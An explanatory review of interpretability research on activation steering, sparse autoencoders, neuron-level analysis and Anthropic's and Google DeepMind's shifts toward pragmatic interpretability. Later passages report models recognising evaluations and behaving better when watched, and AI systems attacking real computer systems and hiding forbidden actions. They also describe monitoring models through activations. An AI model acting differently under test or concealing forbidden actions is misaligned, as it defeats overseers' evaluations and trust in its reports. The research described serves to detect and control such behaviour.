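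Jacob Steinhardt, another machine-learning researcher (commenting as jsteinhardt), argued more broadly that the closest precedent was work on image models, not task arithmetic, and that Turner's team had "adapted some well-explored ideas" to a use it cared about. Steinhardt saw little difference between changing weights and changing activations, since an idea that works for one usually works for the other, or between finding a direction by training and finding it by averaging, since averaging is roughly one step of training. Steinhardt worried that the post's talk of a new way to interact with language models would mislead readers who did not know the earlier work.

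Turner replied that task arithmetic needs finetuning, while activation addition only needs running the model on each prompt and doesn't change the weights. The post had acknowledged that other researchers had already steered language models by adding vectors, but claimed to be the first to do so without using optimisation to find the vector.

Steinhardt was right that the idea had precedents. In 2016 a researcher made a "smile vector" for an image generator by subtracting the average for unsmiling faces from the average for smiling ones, which is almost the same method. Turner was right that the differences matter in practice, because a method that needs two words and no training lets an experimenter try dozens of vectors in an afternoon. The method's success is also informative, because plain subtraction can work only if the model already represents the property in a fairly simple way, whereas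 a vector found by training may change the output by exploiting some quirk of the model.

Hendrycks's most useful question was whether the method that takes less compute performs worse, which the post didn't answer. A commenter who defended Turner's approach agreed that the team should compare the two methods directly, for example on reducing toxic text. In their paper, Turner and colleagues tested toxicity and found that steering lowered the average toxicity score of Meta's OPT model from 0.134 to 0.112, but they left out finetuning because they wanted to compare only lighter methods.

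The post received 98 comments but only one written review, according to LessWrong's topic page *Activation Engineering*. The page also lists about fifty later posts on the subject, so many people had clearly taken up the idea, wherever it came from. That helps explain the post's 18th place in the 2023 Review.

### Steering against prompts and finetuning

The best-known early successor, contrastive activation addition (2024), made steering vectors from many pairs of examples instead of one, so that the quirks of individual pairs would average out. In January 2025, *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues) thoroughly compared steering with the alternatives. It tested a dozen ways to control or read a language model on 500 concepts, using two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model.

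For each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, the researchers collected 72 texts that contained it and 72 that did not. Most methods learned from these texts how to bring the concept into the model's answers, but prompting and sparse autoencoders didn't use them. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction from the concept's description. The autoencoders were already trained and had labelled features to choose from. With each method applied, the model then answered ten ordinary instructions per concept, and another language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, addressed the instruction and was fluent. For steering methods, the researchers used half of the instructions to find the best strength and the other half for the final score.

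The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades *a*, *b* and *c*:

3 / (1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*)

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but any zero makes the overall score zero. A model that writes fluently about the bridge but ignores the question therefore scores zero.

| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trains small changes to activations) | 0.741 |
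| Full finetuning (smaller model, 20 concepts only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA (trains small changes to weights) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained steering vector) | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.165 |

Difference in means is the method most similar to Turner's. It subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, then adds the result to the model's activations. It scored about a quarter as high as prompting. The gap was wider on the larger model, where prompting scored about 1.07 and difference in means no more than 0.32. Stronger steering also made every method's answers less relevant to the instruction, much as large coefficients had damaged GPT-2-XL.

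The same vectors detected concepts very well. When Wu and colleagues used them to tell texts with a concept from texts without it, difference in means had the highest average score of all the methods, 0.942, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So the subtraction finds a direction that tracks the concept, but adding that direction to the activations is a clumsy way to control the model.

AxBench answers Hendrycks's question fairly clearly for everyday control, since adding a vector worked much worse than prompting. It did not test Turner's exact procedure, but a vector made from a single pair of words is unlikely to do better than one averaged over 144 texts. The test favours prompts in one respect, because every concept had a written description and the prompts asked for nothing the model would resist. Steering might still be useful where a prompt would not work.

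Newer methods have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *On representation steering*, by AxBench's lead author, says that methods published since the benchmark showed promise but were not breakthroughs, and that researchers should also compare methods by how much computation they need. Results also depend heavily on how researchers extract the vector. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) calls existing methods "remarkably brittle", because a concept that seems impossible to steer can become fully steerable after a subtle change in the extraction. This is consistent with Turner's trouble with " anger" and "calm", and it means that a failed vector is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept.

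In Turner's later work at Google DeepMind, steering vectors again had to compete with prompts. *Steering Gemini with BiDPO* (2025) describes trained steering vectors that raised early Gemini 1.5 models' scores on a truthfulness test by more than 10 per cent. Prompts worked much better on the next version of Gemini 1.5, and the vectors no longer beat them, so the team ended the project.

Safety researchers have made more use of steering. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic, started from a written description of a trait such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. A language model used the description to write instructions that encourage or discourage the trait, and the researchers subtracted the average activations under the discouraging instructions from those under the encouraging ones. They used the resulting vectors to monitor changes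 in a model's character and to identify training data likely to cause them. They also added the vector for an unwanted trait while finetuning a model on such data, then removed it afterwards. Because the vector already supplied the trait, training changed the weights less in that direction, and the finished model showed less of the trait.

Anthropic also used steering when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025. The model often recognised that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well only for that reason. Prompting is little help here, since telling a model that the situation is real may only make it more suspicious. The testers instead suppressed internal representations connected with being tested, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often.

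## Sparse autoencoders and the search for readable features

An experimenter using a steering vector tests a property chosen in advance, such as anger or weddings. In the autumn of 2023, two groups tried to discover which properties a model represents, without choosing any beforehand. Both used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to split activations into a few recognisable parts.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

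The neurons in a model's MLP layers are the obvious parts to examine, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Knowing that this neuron is active tells us little about what the model is processing.

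Superposition would explain this. Suppose a model represents each recognisable property of a text, or feature, as a direction in activation space. A layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles, but it can hold many more if they overlap slightly. Overlapping features interfere, but this does little harm if only a few are active at once. Each neuron then contributes to many features, so it appears to respond to a mix of unrelated things.

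Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and text with four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron is on in only one context, the model predicts that context's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss (the mean of −ln *p* for the correct token) is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. After failing to train models whose neurons each had one meaning, the Anthropic team decided to train a model normally and separate the meanings afterwards.

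### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. In the version that Huben and colleagues used for the research in the Cunningham post, an encoder turns an activation vector **x** into a list of feature strengths:

**c** = ReLU(*M***x** + **b**)

The matrix *M* has one row per feature, **b** shifts the threshold for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by the feature's direction **f**ᵢ, which is row *i* of *M*, and adds up the results:

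**x̂** = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ**f**ᵢ

Training adjusts *M* and **b** to minimise

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + *α* Σᵢ *c*ᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the sum of the feature strengths, and *α* sets its weight. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise the network could shrink the penalty by using longer directions and smaller strengths.

For example, three features for activations with two entries could have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, for a total strength of 7. It is also 5 times the third direction, for a total strength of 5. Both rebuild the activation perfectly, so the penalty favours the single feature because its total strength is lower.

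That is correct if (0.6, 0.8) represents a single property in the model. If the model stores two separate properties that often occur together, the autoencoder has wrongly merged them. Training cannot distinguish these cases because it uses no information about what later layers do with the activation.

The penalty also makes reconstructions slightly too weak. If only the third feature is active, with strength *s*, the loss is (5 − *s*)² + *αs*, which is lowest at *s* = 5 − *α*/2. With *α* = 0.2, that gives 4.9 instead of 5.

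More powerful methods exist for finding sparse combinations, but Bricken and colleagues preferred a simple encoder because a stronger method might find features that the language model itself cannot use. Finding sparse combinations exactly is computationally intractable in general, so the model can't be doing it either.

### Testing the features in Pythia

Huben and colleagues released their paper in September 2023. They worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. They trained each autoencoder on 5 to 50 million activation vectors, which took less than an hour on one GPU.

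They scored the features automatically. GPT-4 read five passages in which a feature was strongly active and wrote an explanation of the feature. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict how strongly the feature would activate on each token of ten other passages, five that strongly activated it and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Among the first five features in one layer, a feature for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, one for legal terms scored 0.19, and one that GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

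The team compared these scores with those for individual entries of the residual stream, random directions, and directions from two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). In early layers the autoencoder's features scored far higher. By layer 4 of Pythia-70M they scored about the same as ICA's, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage. The test may be partly at fault, since late features are often easiest to explain by their effect on the output, and GPT-4 was not shown that effect.

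A second test used sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". Other researchers had already traced how GPT-2 small does this. Huben and colleagues ran Pythia-410M on such a sentence and on a copy with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob". They copied feature strengths from the second run into the first at layer 11, gradually increasing the number of features, and measured how closely the first run's predictions came to match the second's.

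Sparse autoencoders needed fewer features and smaller changes than PCA to bring the model's predictions close to the target. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so sparsity seems to matter. But the sparsest autoencoders lost more of the original activation, so they could not bring the predictions as close.

### Anthropic's one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues published their study in October 2023. They examined a much simpler model, with one layer and 512 neurons, in much greater depth. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and concentrated on one with 4,096 features.

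One team member rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. The rater looked at weak as well as strong activations, because a neuron can seem to have one meaning when it is strongly active and several when it is weakly active. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons, where a 0 means the rater could not guess what the neuron represented.

The test had only one rater and 162 features and neurons, but an automated test gave a similar result. Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each feature or neuron, then used the explanation to judge which tokens that feature or neuron made more likely. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

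The team traced several features in detail, including one for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens that activate the feature, and 98 per cent of those that activate it with a strength above 5. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When the team held the feature at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers, it produced Arabic script instead. The most similar neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone studying only neurons would probably have missed the feature.

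The Arabic feature often misses the prefix "al-", for which the autoencoder has another feature. Larger autoencoders divide features into narrower ones, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. With 512 features, the autoencoder had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. With 4,096, it had three. One responds mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third, which puzzled the team at first, responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text.

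Nobody would have thought to make a steering vector for the digit feature, which exists because of the tokenizer. The tokenizer usually combines two digits in a row into one token, so the model has learned that a one-digit token is unlikely to be followed by another digit.

Huben and colleagues showed that the method works in models with several layers, but relied mostly on automatic scores. Bricken and colleagues gave much better evidence about individual features, but they studied a one-layer model, which is so simple that each feature affects the output almost directly. They cited the work on larger models as a reason to think their own results would carry over.

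The forum version of *Towards Monosemanticity* was only a link to the paper and the text of an announcement, which may help explain its low ranking in the 2023 Review.

### Whether the features belong to the model

If an autoencoder captured everything in a layer, replacing the activations with its reconstruction would leave the model's output unchanged. When Huben and colleagues did this at layer 2 of Pythia-70M, perplexity rose from 25 to 40, a large drop in performance. Bricken and colleagues' main autoencoder preserved 79 per cent of the MLP layer's contribution to prediction, and their largest preserved 94.5 per cent. More features evidently help, but the team warned that each further gain may need many more.

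Better reconstruction does not guarantee the right features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test on artificial data whose true features the researchers had chosen. Three of four leading designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. Language models may differ from artificial data, but nobody has a list of their true features to check against.

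Features can also change from one training run to the next. Bricken and colleagues trained a second model from a different random start and looked for the closest match to each feature. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons, and the Arabic feature had a match at 0.91. They took this as evidence that features are more than an accident of one run. But a later paper, cited in *FaithfulSAE* (2025), is titled *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*.

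Bricken and colleagues suspected that an ideal set of features exists and that smaller autoencoders summarise it. Huben and colleagues found that accuracy fell smoothly as they increased sparsity, with no obvious natural setting, and saw this as some evidence against a single correct set. A summary can be useful without being unique, but if no single set is correct, a complete list of a model's features is a doubtful goal. Huben and colleagues had hoped that such a list might one day guarantee that a model contains nothing dangerous.

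Sparse autoencoders may also find meaning where there is none. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare the field to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics showed apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. They note that sparse autoencoders, among other methods, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

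Bricken and colleagues had tried this by shuffling their model's weights. The autoencoder still found features for single tokens, but they could not make much sense of the others. Their better defence is that removing or strengthening a feature changed the model's output as the feature's description predicted. The autoencoder had no access to that output during training, so text statistics alone could not have produced this match.

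### Usefulness compared with simpler methods

In August 2023, before either paper appeared, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) questioned in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* whether such research would make AI safer at all. According to the post, interpretability mostly explained behaviour after the fact and had rarely predicted anything. Charbel-Raphaël also doubted that it would let auditors detect deception, warned that a real understanding of models could help developers make them more powerful, and argued that work aimed directly at each safety goal would serve that goal better.

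Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied that this was the wrong way to judge new science, because breakthroughs open up uses that are very hard to imagine beforehand. Another commenter pointed out that the danger of helping developers applies to almost any technique for building aligned models. Both replies are reasonable, but neither gives a reason to expect interpretability to work. Charbel-Raphaël later became more hopeful about the field, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and methods related to steering, but still stood by the post's view of priorities.

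Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024). Other researchers used autoencoder features to remove bias from a classifier, to find unwanted features in a model of human preferences, and to stop a model from writing a certain kind of code. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues called these results promising but noted that each concerned a single example and that not all had been compared rigorously with simpler methods.

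They made such a comparison themselves with probes, which read a property from a model's activations. Probes that used autoencoder features did not consistently beat ordinary ones, even in difficult conditions where the features were supposed to help. The features at first seemed good at spotting misleading patterns and poor-quality data, but simple methods did about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* added that newer autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately, but that this accuracy may be a poor measure of their usefulness.

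Google DeepMind reached a similar result in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt the detector had not been trained on. Linear probes did better than sparse autoencoders and took little compute to run. Partly because of this, the team gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. Autoencoder features also scored low for steering in AxBench, published the same year.

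A probe, however, needs labelled examples of the property it is meant to find. An autoencoder can find a property that nobody was looking for, as it did with base64, but tests of known properties don't measure this ability. One researcher involved in the negative work agreed that discovery was among the few successes, but thought that good uses would have been easier to find if the tool were really powerful. The researcher also listed faults in the features, such as merging separate properties and missing others. The example with (3, 4) shows how the penalty can cause merging.

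### A return to neurons

Late in 2026, researchers at Goodfire challenged the reason for using autoencoders. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons. The best-known such neuron, in the image model InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks that it detects a V shape common to both.

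Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its design but the same size and training data. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were in the new version. If a shortage of neurons had made the original hard to interpret, the new version should have been hard to interpret too. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting their positive and negative outputs separately, but concedes that this figure depends on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which are sensibly related but hardly a single property.

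*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of a related model, removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations and found that the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. This partly answers the concern that neurons look interpretable only when strongly active, since the weak activations seem to matter little. Written descriptions of neurons also predicted with 95 per cent accuracy which passages a neuron would respond to, when the alternative was random text. That comparison is fairly easy, and the team accepts that some neurons are polysemantic.

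Others were unconvinced by Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings. The Goodfire results weaken the assumption that researchers must untangle a modern model before they can study it. But they don't contradict the 2023 ratings, which came from a one-layer model with only 512 neurons.

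### From complete explanations to nearer uses

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems where it could measure progress. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave the example of Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that recognised when it was being tested, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this standard rewards any method that beats simple ones on a test, even if it doesn't help anyone understand the model better. The objection has some force, because a technique for understanding models may need years before it is useful. But without any practical test, it is hard to tell whether such a technique is progressing slowly or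 failing.

Anthropic researchers have kept the autoencoder but replaced its list of features with ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had recognised a test without saying so. The team confirmed its findings by other methods, which was necessary because the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions, and *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that the describing model can invent thoughts.

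Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's whole interpretability team had changed direction. The team had mainly aimed to explain networks fully by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact, but this had proved difficult. It now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Reading what models write may therefore reveal less. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Anthropic already monitors models in use with tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools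 reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
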